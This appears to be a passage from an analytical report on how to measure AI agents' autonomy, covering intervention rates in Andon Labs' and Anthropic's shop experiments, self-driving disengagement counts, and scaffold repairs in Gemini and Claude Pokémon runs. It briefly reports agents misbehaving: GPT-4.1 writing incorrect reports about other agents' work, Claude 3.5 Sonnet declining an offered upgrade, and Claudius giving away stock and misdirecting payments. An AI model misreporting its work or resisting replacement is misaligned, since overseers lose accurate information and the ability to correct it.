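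Andon Labs came close to doing this for the next decision, whether to hire a particular replacement. The candidate had missed the first interview, but Luna and the models in all 21 replays still recommended hiring them. When Andon Labs reminded the models how the dismissed employee had behaved, 18 of the 21 replays switched to checking references before hiring. In the real case, Luna could not reach any of the referees, but gave the candidate a paid trial shift and recommended hiring again. The models did the same in 17 of the 21 replays, so the reminder changed the plan in most replays but the final recommendation in only four. In the shop, the operators finally required one confirmed reference before hiring, which counts as an instruction on the scale above, and the candidate did not get the job.

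### One episode, several rates

The log of the dismissal contains at least five human acts: three prompts, a review and the conversation with the employee. Whether five is a lot depends on what it is compared with. Pirate Wires gives the opening date as 1 April, 135 days before the announcement. Luna claimed to make "dozens of decisions daily", which can be cautiously read as 24 a day.

| Denominator | Number | Human acts in this episode |
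|---|---|---|
| Days of operation | 135 | One every 27 days |
| Decisions by Luna, at 24 a day | 3,240 | One per 648 decisions |
| Dismissals | 1 | Five per dismissal |

An operator could truthfully advertise one intervention per 648 decisions, and a critic could just as truthfully answer that the decision everyone had heard of needed five. (The shop's overall rate must be higher than the first two figures, because the operators also did other things, such as dealing with a broken checkout tool.)

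The denominator of an intervention rate should match the claim being made. If Andon Labs says that Luna handles the shop's daily business, interventions per decision is a fair measure. If the company says that Luna manages staff, it should measure interventions per staffing decision. The published accounts describe at least five staffing decisions: three hires before the dismissal, the dismissal, and the rejected replacement. The operators steered at least two of these five, or 40%.

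The numerator also depends on what counts as an intervention. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, citing *TIME*, reports that Andon Labs said its staff step in only to stop Luna from breaking the law or acting unethically. Petersson did not think the dismissal was illegal or unethical, so under that definition, which covers only vetoes, it involved no interventions. The Next Web counts too much as human involvement when it says that every decision of consequence has followed a human prompt. Luna made consequential decisions when it chose the shop's stock and hired its first staff, and the only known prompt for many of these was the original instruction to open a shop, which is the kind of instruction every agent starts with.

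A low intervention rate can also mean that the agent does very little. An employee told Pirate Wires that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" as a supervisor. The operators apparently left Luna alone during the weeks when it was letting late arrivals pass, so a simple count of interventions would make this its most independent period as a manager. Their first prompt raised the intervention rate but improved Luna's management. The log should therefore include omissions, listing the 11 late arrivals that Luna never formally recorded alongside the five human acts.

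### Disengagements in self-driving cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has for years required companies testing self-driving cars to report a similar count. They report "disengagements", which are occasions when the autonomous mode switches off because the technology has failed or because the safety driver has to take over to keep the car safe. Journalists and companies soon began to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement.

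In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo, Google's sister company. Baidu had one disengagement per 18,050 miles, and Waymo had one per 13,219. But Baidu had driven only about 108,000 miles, with six disengagements, while Waymo had driven about 1.45 million, with 110. Three more takeovers by Baidu's drivers would have put it behind Waymo.

The count has other weaknesses. A mile on an empty suburban road is easier than a mile in central San Francisco, so a company can improve its rate by choosing easier routes. Companies also have to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety, and they may judge differently. Worst of all, a safety driver who knows that the company wants a low number has a reason to wait longer before grabbing the wheel. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, argued in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020) that the rate was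 a poor guide to whether a car was ready for commercial service.

An agent in a public experiment may need fewer interventions during a quiet week in an established shop than during the shop's opening week, because the work is easier. Operators who promise few interventions may also let an agent upset a customer when a short message would have prevented it. They can reduce that temptation by publishing the harm the agent did as well as the help it received, since holding back would then reduce the recorded help but increase the recorded harm.

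### How AI laboratories count unaided work

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much their agents do alone. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Tasks of a stated size are a much better denominator than days or miles.

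The overall success rate still depends on which tasks people hand over. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If a laboratory handed over equal numbers of each, its agents would succeed at 52% overall. Switching to four monitoring tasks for every coding task would raise the figure to about 68% without any improvement in the agents. In practice the rate may well fall instead, because people tend to give harder work to an agent they have learned to trust. An outsider therefore needs the success rate for each type of task as well as the total.

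Google DeepMind instead counted the code changes that needed human help. In October 2026 it reported that about 88% still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The two companies counted different kinds of work. A code change can be a one-line correction or a week's work, and "steer or contribute" could cover anything from a leading question to writing half the code. The remaining 12% therefore doesn't show that Google's agents are about a quarter as independent as OpenAI's.

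Operators who publish only their interruptions can look most hands-off when they are supervising most closely, because someone who approves each action separately has little need to interrupt. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it work without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They had stopped checking every step beforehand and stepped in when they saw something going wrong.

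## Separating the model from repairs to its scaffold

Operators can also repair the scaffold when an agent keeps failing at the same point, as Project Vend's operators did by adding tools. The agent then continues from where it was with better software, and a log of only the operators' messages would not show why it stopped failing.

Gemini Plays Pokémon is a well-documented example. On 28 March 2025, Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt at Pokémon Blue. In this 1990s Game Boy game, the player explores towns, caves and mazes, trains creatures to fight, and wins by beating the Pokémon League.

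### How a repair can decide the outcome without giving a hint

In April the agent got stuck in the Rocket Hideout, where some floor tiles send the player spinning across a maze. On 14 April Zhang added a pathfinder, a second instance of Gemini with instructions for planning routes. According to the stream's notice, quoted in an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, this "enabled it to solve" the maze. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the instructions as telling the model to simulate a route-finding algorithm and check the result against the map. The instructions it describes do not include the route through the Rocket Hideout.

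Zhang still did part of the work of getting through. He noticed that the agent was stuck, decided that the problem was route planning rather than, say, memory, and chose a remedy. An agent playing alone would have had to do this itself.

Even a general instruction can be a response to a specific failure. Zhang once edited the prompt to discourage the agent from planning routes across several floors, explaining that he had noticed it "developing hallucinations". The edit didn't tell the agent which route to take, but only someone who had watched the agent go wrong would have thought to write it.

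Such repairs matter a lot in a long game because the agent has to get past every obstacle. In a game with 20 obstacles, an agent might have a 95% chance of getting past each of 17 but only a 10% chance at each of the other three. If any failure leaves it stuck for good, its chance of finishing is about 1 in 2,400, even though it can handle most of the game. If the operator repairs the scaffold until those three obstacles are as easy as the rest, the chance rises to more than 1 in 3. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a paper on telling a model's failures from its scaffold's, makes the related point that a scaffold with extensive support for one task may be doing part of that task itself.

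### The first run

Zhang wanted to develop the scaffold in public during the first run, so he changed it as difficulties came up. By the end, it had four main aids.

| Aid | What it did | What it left to the main agent |
|---|---|---|
| Text map | Listed explored tiles by type (water, grass, spinner) and counted visits to each, using data from the game's memory | Deciding where to go |
| Pathfinder | Planned a route to a destination | Choosing the destination and when to ask |
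| Boulder-puzzle helper | Worked out how to push boulders onto switches, given the rules of the puzzle | Recognising the puzzle and carrying out the moves |
| Critic | Reviewed the last 100 actions every 25 turns, pointed out errors and suggested what to do next | Judging the advice |

The pathfinder, the boulder helper and the critic are all Gemini with narrower instructions. When the pathfinder finds a way through a maze, Gemini has done the reasoning, but Zhang decided that it should reason about routes separately. The agent also depended heavily on the text map, which ordinary code produced. Gemini 2.5 Pro was poor at reading the Game Boy screen, and it played about as well when Zhang removed the images for part of the game. It was mostly playing from text that Zhang's software had extracted from the game's memory.

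It is less clear that the agent needed the boulder helper. Zhang added it in Victory Road, the last cave before the League, after the agent had solved two of the four puzzles there and was making slow progress on the other two, which it might eventually have solved without the helper.

Viewers asked whether all this was cheating. On his information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang replied that it was not. He wrote that his interventions had improved the agent's general reasoning and had never included a walkthrough or directions for a particular area. He admitted one exception, when he told the agent to talk to a certain character twice to get an item it needed, the Lift Key. The second conversation is necessary only because of a bug that the game's makers later fixed. He also pointed out that the developer of Claude Plays Pokémon, the stream that inspired his, had made similar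 refinements before going live.

Zhang was open about refining the scaffold, and developing software in front of an audience isn't cheating. But refining it during a run differs from refining it beforehand, because Gemini kept all the progress it had made with earlier versions. Claude's scaffold had to work from the opening screen onwards. The Lift Key may not have been the only exception. According to the LessWrong post, Zhang also told the agent directly to stay on the maze floor of the Rocket Hideout and solve it. The agent refused and left the floor, but the instruction was still an intervention.

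Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025, using software that its developer repaired during the run. An accurate headline would have included the repairs.

### The second run

On 22 May, after abandoning a five-day-old attempt, Zhang restarted the agent with an empty memory. This time he promised to intervene only if a system limitation left the agent "hard-stuck", and he warned that he might wait weeks before deciding that it was. If so, he would repair the scaffold and restart the run from the beginning.

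That last condition is the best part of the rule because a repaired agent would have had to play the whole game again, so no repair could rescue a run that was already failing.

The exception for a hard-stuck agent is reasonable too, because a scaffold can create obstacles that the game doesn't have. Google's report describes such an obstacle on the Cycling Road, where a slope pushes the player south. The scaffold's delays between button presses made it impossible to walk off two of the tiles, although a person with a Game Boy could have pressed the buttons fast enough. The agent landed on one of them and was stuck for four hours until it used Fly, a move that carries the player to a town visited earlier. If none of its creatures had known Fly, the run might have ended there because of the scaffold.

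However, Zhang didn't define "hard-stuck", and his rule allowed any number of restarts. An agent that succeeded on its tenth attempt would have satisfied the rule as well as one that succeeded on its first. Operators who adopt such a rule should set a limit in advance, such as ten days without a new milestone, and publish failed attempts.

### What the halved playing time shows

According to Google's report, the first run took 813 hours of playing time and the second took 406.5, exactly half. The second run also went through the Seafoam Islands, an optional dungeon that the report calls probably the hardest in the game, so the true improvement was somewhat larger.

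The second run shows that the model could play the whole game with the finished scaffold and no further repairs. The first run could not show this because no single version of the scaffold had been in use from start to finish, and a late change might have broken something the agent needed in the opening hours.

The difference in time doesn't measure how much the repairs helped, because Zhang also switched to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The instructions changed too. In the second run, Gemini was told to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. It had wasted many hours looking for an item called Tea, which exists only in later remakes. The new instruction seems to have prevented some such errors, although Google's report adds that it may also have suppressed useful knowledge.

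Readers can't easily tell from Zhang's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, when such changes were made. He promises "no changes to prompts or tooling" after the reset, but also mentions "minor harness improvements". He may have meant that nothing would change once the run had started.

Luck could explain some of the difference too. In the Safari Zone, where the player has only 500 steps to find two essential items, the agent needed 17 attempts in the first run and 5 in the second. An agent with a constant 1-in-11 chance of success per attempt would succeed within five attempts 38% of the time and need 17 or more 22% of the time, so two runs of the same agent could easily differ this much.

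Google calls the second run "fully autonomous". That fairly describes what happened after 22 May, but the scaffold already contained weeks of Zhang's diagnoses. Still, the scaffold couldn't play the game by itself. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, often failed to find even simple routes with the same scaffold. To separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, Zhang would have had to run the older Gemini on the finished scaffold and the newer Gemini on the scaffold of 28 March.

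### Comparing Gemini with Claude

While the first run was still going, Google employees were promoting it as a success against Claude, which was playing the nearly identical Pokémon Red. Gemini had got almost twice as far as Claude in about 68,000 actions, compared with Claude's 215,000. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, did mention that Claude had "a different agent harness".

The LessWrong post argued that this difference made the comparison meaningless. Both agents had screenshots, data from the game's memory, a critic and help with navigation. But Gemini had more detailed labels and the text map, and the map is a considerable advantage for a model that can't read the screen well. Claude had a tool that walked it to any valid spot on the screen, which the post called arguably better than Gemini's pathfinder. A commenter strongly disagreed, because the pathfinder could plan a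 route halfway across a known map. People who followed both streams closely could not agree on which agent had more help.

The post also objected that Zhang was changing Gemini's scaffold during the run and that any single run depends heavily on luck. Gemini had just failed in the Safari Zone because its bag was full. A rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs, which might take a year. Zhang agreed with the main objection. When a Reddit user asked why Gemini was doing so much better, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

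Another commenter replied that nobody had claimed the streams were a rigorous test, and that getting so far with a fairly light scaffold was still a win for Gemini. That is a good defence of Gemini's achievement, but it doesn't help rank the two models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons.

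One run on each of two scaffolds can't show that the scaffold caused a difference in the outcome. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that on one set of hard tasks, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same agent.

### Letting the agent repair its own scaffold

In his later runs Zhang handed much of the repair work to the agent. He removed the helpers he had designed for Pokémon Blue and gave Gemini general tools for writing code, keeping notes and creating helpers of its own. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, took this further and tried to automate the developer's job. They compared three scaffolds on Pokémon Red and Pokémon Emerald, a later game in the series:

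- The minimal scaffold has screenshots, a text map of the visible area, the buttons and a generic prompt.
- The expert scaffold adds aids that people built by hand, including a pathfinding program, a damage calculator, helper agents and a list of objectives.
- The self-refining scaffold starts out like the minimal one, and the model improves it during play.

The improvements come from a refiner, which is the same model in a different role. After a warm-up period, the refiner regularly reads the record of recent play and looks for signs of failure, such as walking in circles, tool errors, stalled objectives and missed chances to explore. It then edits the scaffold in four passes. In the first, it rewrites the agent's instructions. In the second, it creates, corrects or deletes helper agents. In the third, it turns successful action sequences into reusable skills and repairs code that crashed.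 In the fourth, it adds missing facts to the memory and updates old ones. The game doesn't restart, and the agent takes its next step with the edited scaffold.

On both games, the self-refining scaffold closed most of the gap in button presses between the minimal and expert scaffolds. The results on Emerald depended heavily on the model. Each run lasted 24 hours. Completion is the share of 31 milestones reached up to the third of the game's eight gyms, so even 100% is well short of finishing the game. The costs are what Karten and colleagues spent on the model.

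| Gemini 3 model | Minimal scaffold | Self-refining scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130, starting from scratch |
| Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42, starting with the scaffold from an earlier run |
| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3% to 13%, for a similar or higher cost |

For Pro, the strongest model, the main benefit was a 40% lower cost, since it could reach nearly every milestone anyway. Flash gained three percentage points but cost 40% more, and its results varied so much that the gain could easily be chance. Flash-Lite did worse with the self-refining scaffold, reaching only one to four milestones with any version of it, compared with about six with the minimal scaffold. Karten and colleagues conclude that a model must be capable enough to use the scaffold's components properly. Flash-Lite also had to act as its own refiner, so a model that played badly was diagnosing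 its mistakes and writing its tools.

A result from a single scaffold can therefore mislead. Someone who tested Flash-Lite only on the self-refining scaffold would underestimate the model, and someone who tested Pro only on the minimal scaffold would overestimate its running cost.

### What the minimal scaffold still supplies

Karten and colleagues write that their method removes the human fully from the loop of repairs and uses no "domain scaffolding". No human made repairs during a run, but people had already done a lot for the agent. The minimal scaffold includes a text map, taken from the game's memory, that marks walls, walkable tiles, ledges, characters and objects. The map also covers a few tiles just off the screen. Software enlarges the image and waits after each action for the animations to finish. The map contains no walkthrough and little that a player couldn't see, but it gives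 a model that reads images poorly an error-free description of the scene.

People also designed the refiner. They wrote its editing tools, chose the four parts of the scaffold it may edit and told it which failures to look for. They had learned about those failures by watching Gemini play for thousands of hours. The refiner finds the specific fix itself, but where it looks depends partly on Zhang's experience.

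### Recording versions and their authors

Operators who want to separate the model's work from their own should start by numbering and dating every version of the scaffold and saving its full text. A summary is not enough, because it can leave out small changes that matter. *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* reports that it helped to write "CHECK HERE" on every unexplored tile, a change that a summary might have reduced to "improved map labels".

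The record of each change should also show who made it, and "human" or "agent" is often too simple an answer. Karten and colleagues describe the pathfinder and boulder helper as hand-authored, while Google's report says that Gemini wrote most of their prompts. Both can be right if Zhang decided what to build and Gemini drafted the text, so it is clearer to record separately who decided on a change and who wrote it.

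| Change | Who noticed the problem | Who chose the remedy | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder in Pokémon Blue | Zhang | Zhang | Mostly Gemini |
| Menu tool in Pokémon Yellow Legacy, a later run | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| A new skill in *Continual Harness* | The refiner | The refiner | The refiner |

The record should include changes the agent wrote, even harmful ones. The menu tool in the table was meant to select the Power Plant as a Fly destination. The agent called it in the wrong format, so the tool never ran, but the agent believed it was working and repeated the faulty call 842 times. It was stuck for 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours, until it scrolled through every destination and found that the Power Plant was not listed. No human wrote the tool, so the lost time counts against the agent, just as a good tool would count in its favour.

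The operators should then publish the differences between versions. Claude Plays Pokémon has a partial public list. Levine quotes its entries for Claude Opus 4.5, including a change that stopped the navigation tool from accidentally leading the agent onto spinning tiles. Such a list also shows which statistics are still comparable. By the time Claude Opus 4.7 beat Pokémon Red in May 2026, its developer had added tools for zooming in and saving screenshots, and had let it press more buttons per turn. As a commenter on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* pointed out, the last change lowers the number of turns even if the agent plays no better, so button presses would be a fairer count. The developer had also removed some older aids, including the critic, so the new scaffold was not simply stronger than the old one.

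Researchers have proposed similar rules for formal tests. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, calls for reporting the scaffold's version number with every result. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes also disclosing changes made during a run.

### Repeating the task in frozen runs

After finishing the repairs, the operators should publish the final scaffold and repeat the task from the beginning without changing the scaffold during the run. If the agent succeeds, that shows this version of the scaffold is sufficient for the task. Ideally, the operators would use the same model as before, so that any improvement can't be due to a better model.

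In a frozen run, the operators should stop editing the scaffold, but the agent can keep editing it. In *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), a Princeton thesis, agents that inherited a scaffold from an earlier run progressed up to 20% faster in the early game. But if the inherited scaffold could no longer change, they did worse as the game became harder. An agent's ability to adapt its own tools is part of what the experiment tests. Choosing which scaffold the agent inherits is still a human contribution, and Karten and colleagues chose one from a successful run.

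The operators should also repeat the task with scaffolds of different strengths, for example with all the aids, without the helpers, and with only the screen and buttons. A stronger scaffold doesn't always improve the score. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, gave an agent that selects training data five levels of guidance. One strict research procedure lowered its average score from 33.7 to 32.9, while another raised it to 34.0 and produced the best single result. They recommend reporting the scaffold's strength alongside the score.

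By spring 2026, Gemini had beaten Pokémon Blue in Gemini Plays Pokémon without the minimap or the ready-made pathfinder and boulder helper, although it could write its own navigation programs. These later wins are better evidence of the model's own ability than the first one, because Zhang had supplied less of the solution. But they used newer models, so they don't show whether the Gemini of May 2025 could have won without those aids.

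When a model plays from screenshots alone, its operators contribute very little during play. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed this way, without maps or navigation aids. In *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze confirmed the result but found that the model used knowledge of the game that never appeared on screen. A model without a scaffold still has what it learned from walkthroughs that people wrote.

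The main obstacle to all this repetition is the time and money it takes. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon*, nobody had run full playthroughs of all the models on the same scaffold as of December 2025 for that reason. It takes less of both to save the game just before an obstacle and replay only that part. Zhang could have saved it at the entrance to the Rocket Hideout and given the same model ten attempts with the pathfinder and ten without. If Gemini had solved the maze nine times with the pathfinder and never without it, the pathfinder would deserve much of the credit for the agent's further progress. If Gemini had solved the maze about as often either way, the success after 14 April was probably luck.

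## Restarts, replaced models and before-and-after comparisons

If Zhang had published only the one attempt that worked out of ten at the same maze, his viewers couldn't have told whether the agent was reliable or just lucky. Restarting a whole run creates the same problem on a larger scale, so any report of a success should include the number of attempts that came before it.

### How restarts raise the chance of a success

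Suppose an agent has a probability p of reaching its goal in any one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Operators who are willing to restart it four times will therefore usually have a success to show, even though the agent usually fails. With a 13% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five is still about even.

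The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that p stays the same. Real restarts can violate either assumption, so the formula can overstate or understate how much they help. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the scaffold contains a bug that makes the goal unreachable, and that the agent always succeeds if there is no bug. Its chance of success is 20% on the first attempt and still 20% after five, because the bug would make all five fail. If the agent or its operators learn from each failure, restarts help more than the formula predicts. An agent whose chance rises from 20% to 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% over five attempts has a 93% chance of at least one success.

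### What the agent keeps, and why the operators restart

If the operators wipe the agent's memory before a restart, the new attempt is a fresh test of the agent. If they let it keep its notes, the new attempt is closer to a continuation of the earlier one. Karten and colleagues found a benefit from this kind of carryover in Pokémon Red. Agents that began a new game with a scaffold from an earlier run, and kept refining it, needed fewer button presses to reach every milestone than agents that started from scratch.

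Old notes can also hurt an agent's performance. Viewers of Claude Plays Pokémon reported that an early run ended with notes full of false beliefs about where to go next. Operators who keep good notes and wipe bad ones are choosing what the agent knows, which is an intervention. Even after a wipe, the operators remember the earlier run and may build what they learned into the scaffold.

When a power cut forces a restart, operators can fairly leave the interrupted attempt out of the success rate, because the power cut isn't evidence about the agent's ability. They must still count any attempt that they ended because the agent was failing.

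| | Memory wiped | Memory kept |
|---|---|---|
| **Restart after a technical fault** | List the attempt, but leave it out of the success rate | Treat both parts as one interrupted run |
| **Restart after a failure** | Count a separate, failed attempt | Report all the time and money spent since the first attempt |

Operators who have watched a run go badly have an incentive to find a technical fault as grounds for restarting it. They can guard against this by listing in advance the faults that justify a restart.

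The Gemini reset of May 2025 fits neither row. Zhang abandoned his five-day-old attempt because Claude Plays Pokémon was relaunching with a new model, Claude 4, and viewers wanted to watch the two agents start together. Google's *Gemini 2.5* calls the run that began on 22 May the second run and leaves out the abandoned one. Counting that one, three runs began, two finished, and one was stopped for a reason unrelated to the agent.

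Zhang's information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, doesn't record how far the agent had got in the abandoned run. That run could have included up to 120 hours of play, more than a quarter of the time the successful run needed. A record of the agent's progress would let a sceptic check that the run wasn't already in trouble when Zhang abandoned it. The omission probably makes little difference, since the relaunch was a public event that he didn't control.

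### Replacing the model during a run

Operators can also replace the model and let the run continue, as a football coach substitutes a tired player. AI Village's first fundraiser lasted 30 days in 2025 and collected $1,984 for two charities. It had four agents at a time but seven models in all, according to Tekofsky:

- GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons the operators couldn't work out. They replaced it with GPT-4.1 on day 12.
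- OpenAI's o1 was trying to become the team's Reddit specialist when Reddit suspended it for being a bot. Its successor, o3, took over on day 13.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted much the same tasks as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and did them worse. A viewer asked whether it wanted an upgrade, and it refused and promised to do better. The operators replaced it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on day 23.

Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest performer, stayed throughout. The original models worked about 75 of the 120 agent-days (four agents over 30 days), and their replacements worked about 45. "Four AI agents raised $1,984" is therefore true of the team, but people kept changing which models were on it. Without those changes, the team would have kept an agent that was inactive when it was supposed to be working.

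A newer model didn't always help. GPT-4.1 stayed awake, but it wrote incorrect reports about the other agents' work and took on tasks and then dropped them, until the operators prompted it to go back to sleep.

Substitutions also make it harder to compare the models with each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro had about eight days and joined a campaign that already had a donation page and a Twitter account. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had set up both, had 30 days. To compare them fairly, a reader would need to know each model's dates, what it inherited and what it did.

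When results improve after a restart or a change of model, the improvement may have other causes. This applies to comparisons between AI Village's 2025 and 2026 fundraisers, but the clearest example is Project Vend, where nearly everything about the business changed between a bad start and a profitable autumn.

### Project Vend, phase one

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase of an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator, stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius's instructions said that it owned the business, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack.

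Andon Labs restocked the shop for an hourly fee. It also played the wholesaler, without telling Claudius. Claudius could search the real web for products, but its email tool couldn't send real emails, so its orders went to Andon Labs. This limits what Anthropic can claim about the agent. Claudius did find suppliers, including two sellers of Dutch products when someone asked for Chocomel, a chocolate milk. But it never had to persuade a real wholesaler to answer, or argue with one about a wrong delivery.

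Customers soon changed the business with two ideas that Claudius adopted. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in *Reality*, a June 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, that the team had expected Claudius to study its sales and choose snacks accordingly. They hadn't designed the shop for special orders. Then an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, which started a craze for what Claudius called "specialty metal items". Another employee suggested taking pre-orders for unusual goods, and Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service.

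The shop lost money, most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, because it had quoted prices without looking up the cost. It also gave discount codes to anyone who argued for them, gave some items away, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind.

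Anthropic's staff contributed to these losses but also tried to prevent them. One employee asked why Claudius offered a 25% employee discount when 99% of its customers were employees. Claudius agreed with the point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but brought them back within days. Claudius would not have had metal cubes to sell at a loss without the staff's jokes, but setting prices was its job, and a competent shopkeeper could have made money from the craze.

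Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a vending business. It attributed many of Claudius's mistakes to a lack of scaffolding and predicted that better prompts and business tools would help. Anthropic used a different model in phase two, so that phase couldn't test the prediction.

### Everything that changed in phase two

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), its December report on phase two, described a much healthier business. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the chart of weekly results shows heavy losses in April and May and a profit every week from October. By then the operators had made at least nine kinds of change, and the customers had changed too.

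| Change | How it could raise profits |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7 | Better decisions of every kind |
| New instructions made Claudius check prices and delivery times before giving a quote | Fewer sales below cost |
| Claudius got customer records, a stock list showing what each item had cost, and a web browser | Fewer errors and cheaper suppliers |
| Claudius could create payment links | Customers paid before the shop ordered |
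| Andon Labs ran several branches of Claudius in parallel | Less confusion when many customers wrote at once |
| A chief-executive agent, Seymour Cash, supervised Claudius | Fewer discounts |
| A merchandise agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts, hats and stress balls | New products that Claudius didn't have to manage |
| New machines opened in San Francisco, New York and London | More customers |
| Andon Labs bought a laser etcher | Cheaper engraving on tungsten cubes |
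| Employees tired of pressing for discounts | Fewer giveaways |

Anthropic still gave Claudius no way to pay for purchases on the web, so that it would always check with a human first. The human could then stop a disastrous purchase. An outsider would need to know how many purchases humans refused or changed to judge how much this safeguard mattered. According to Latent Space, the agents could buy from Amazon themselves by June 2026, so later results come from a different setup.

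Anthropic acknowledges that there is no "completely clean demarcation" between the phases and that it kept changing the system throughout. "Phase two" therefore refers to a period rather than a single set-up that another company could copy and expect to profit from.

The profit chart also combines all the locations, which by itself makes losing weeks rarer. Suppose one machine makes an average of $30 a week, with a typical swing (standard deviation) of $60. If its weekly results follow a bell curve, it loses money in about 31% of weeks. Four such machines with independent results average $120 a week together, with a typical swing of $120, and lose money in about 16% of weeks, even though no machine does better. This effect can't explain how heavy losses turned into steady profits, but it may have made the recovery look smoother than it was at each machine.

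### What the chief-executive agent contributed

Anthropic published more figures on the addition of Seymour Cash than on any other change. The operators wanted someone to say no to Claudius, so they gave it Cash as a boss, with sales targets and the power to approve financial decisions. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Cash also refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.

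Those numbers make Cash look more successful than it was, because it approved about eight requests for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A refund costs the shop the full price, while a discount costs it only part of the price.

Whether this exchange saved money depends on how many discounts and refunds the shop gave before, which can't be worked out from the percentages. Suppose the shop used to give 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 each month. If discounts then fall by 80% and refunds triple, the shop saves $160 on discounts but pays $200 more in refunds, so it is $40 worse off. If it had started with only two refunds a month, the same percentage changes would leave it $120 better off.

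The fall in discounts is itself a before-and-after comparison, and Cash, the chief executive, was not the only possible cause. Better prompts also discouraged discounts, and customers were asking for fewer. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money in spite of Cash, which seems fair. It suggested that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both agents ran on the same model. Backlund recalled in Latent Space that Cash would begin as a tough manager, hear about a customer's difficult situation and agree to an exception. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

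Backlund found that the pair worked together better by June 2026, with a newer Sonnet model. Cash handled new projects and Claudius handled daily requests. Claudius had also become better at avoiding low quotes, so it had less need for a strict boss. This suggests that the older model was part of the problem, so a 2025 judgement about chief-executive agents may not hold for the same arrangement with a different model.

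### Crediting the model, the tools and the etcher

Some changes are easier to assess because it is clear how they would lead to the result. Claudius had sold goods below cost without checking their cost, which the new stock list always showed, so the list probably prevented some of those sales, whatever else changed. Anthropic also reports that making a profit on tungsten cubes became "markedly easier" once Andon Labs could engrave logos itself. Clothius deserves credit for finding a way to sell some of the cubes at a profit, but Andon Labs bought the engraving machine, and the demand came from employees.

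Customers and operators also share the credit for the rest of the merchandise. Andon Labs created Clothius because branded goods were among the most common requests. Clothius was evidently better at meeting requests than at pricing all its products. The stress ball, the most popular custom product, had a profit margin of over 40%, according to The Decoder, while the shop's own branded hats sold at a 50% loss.

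The effects of the new model and the new tools are much harder to separate, since each may have made the other more useful. Invented weekly results for the four combinations of old or new model with old or new tools illustrate this.

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | $100 loss | $60 loss |
| **New model** | $70 loss | $50 profit |

In this shop, new tools alone are worth $40 a week and a new model alone is worth $30. Together they are worth $150, because only the new model uses the new tools well. An operator who upgraded the tools first would credit the model with $110, and one who upgraded the model first would credit it with $30. Project Vend provides results only for the old model with the old tools and the new model with the new tools, and many other things changed between the two.

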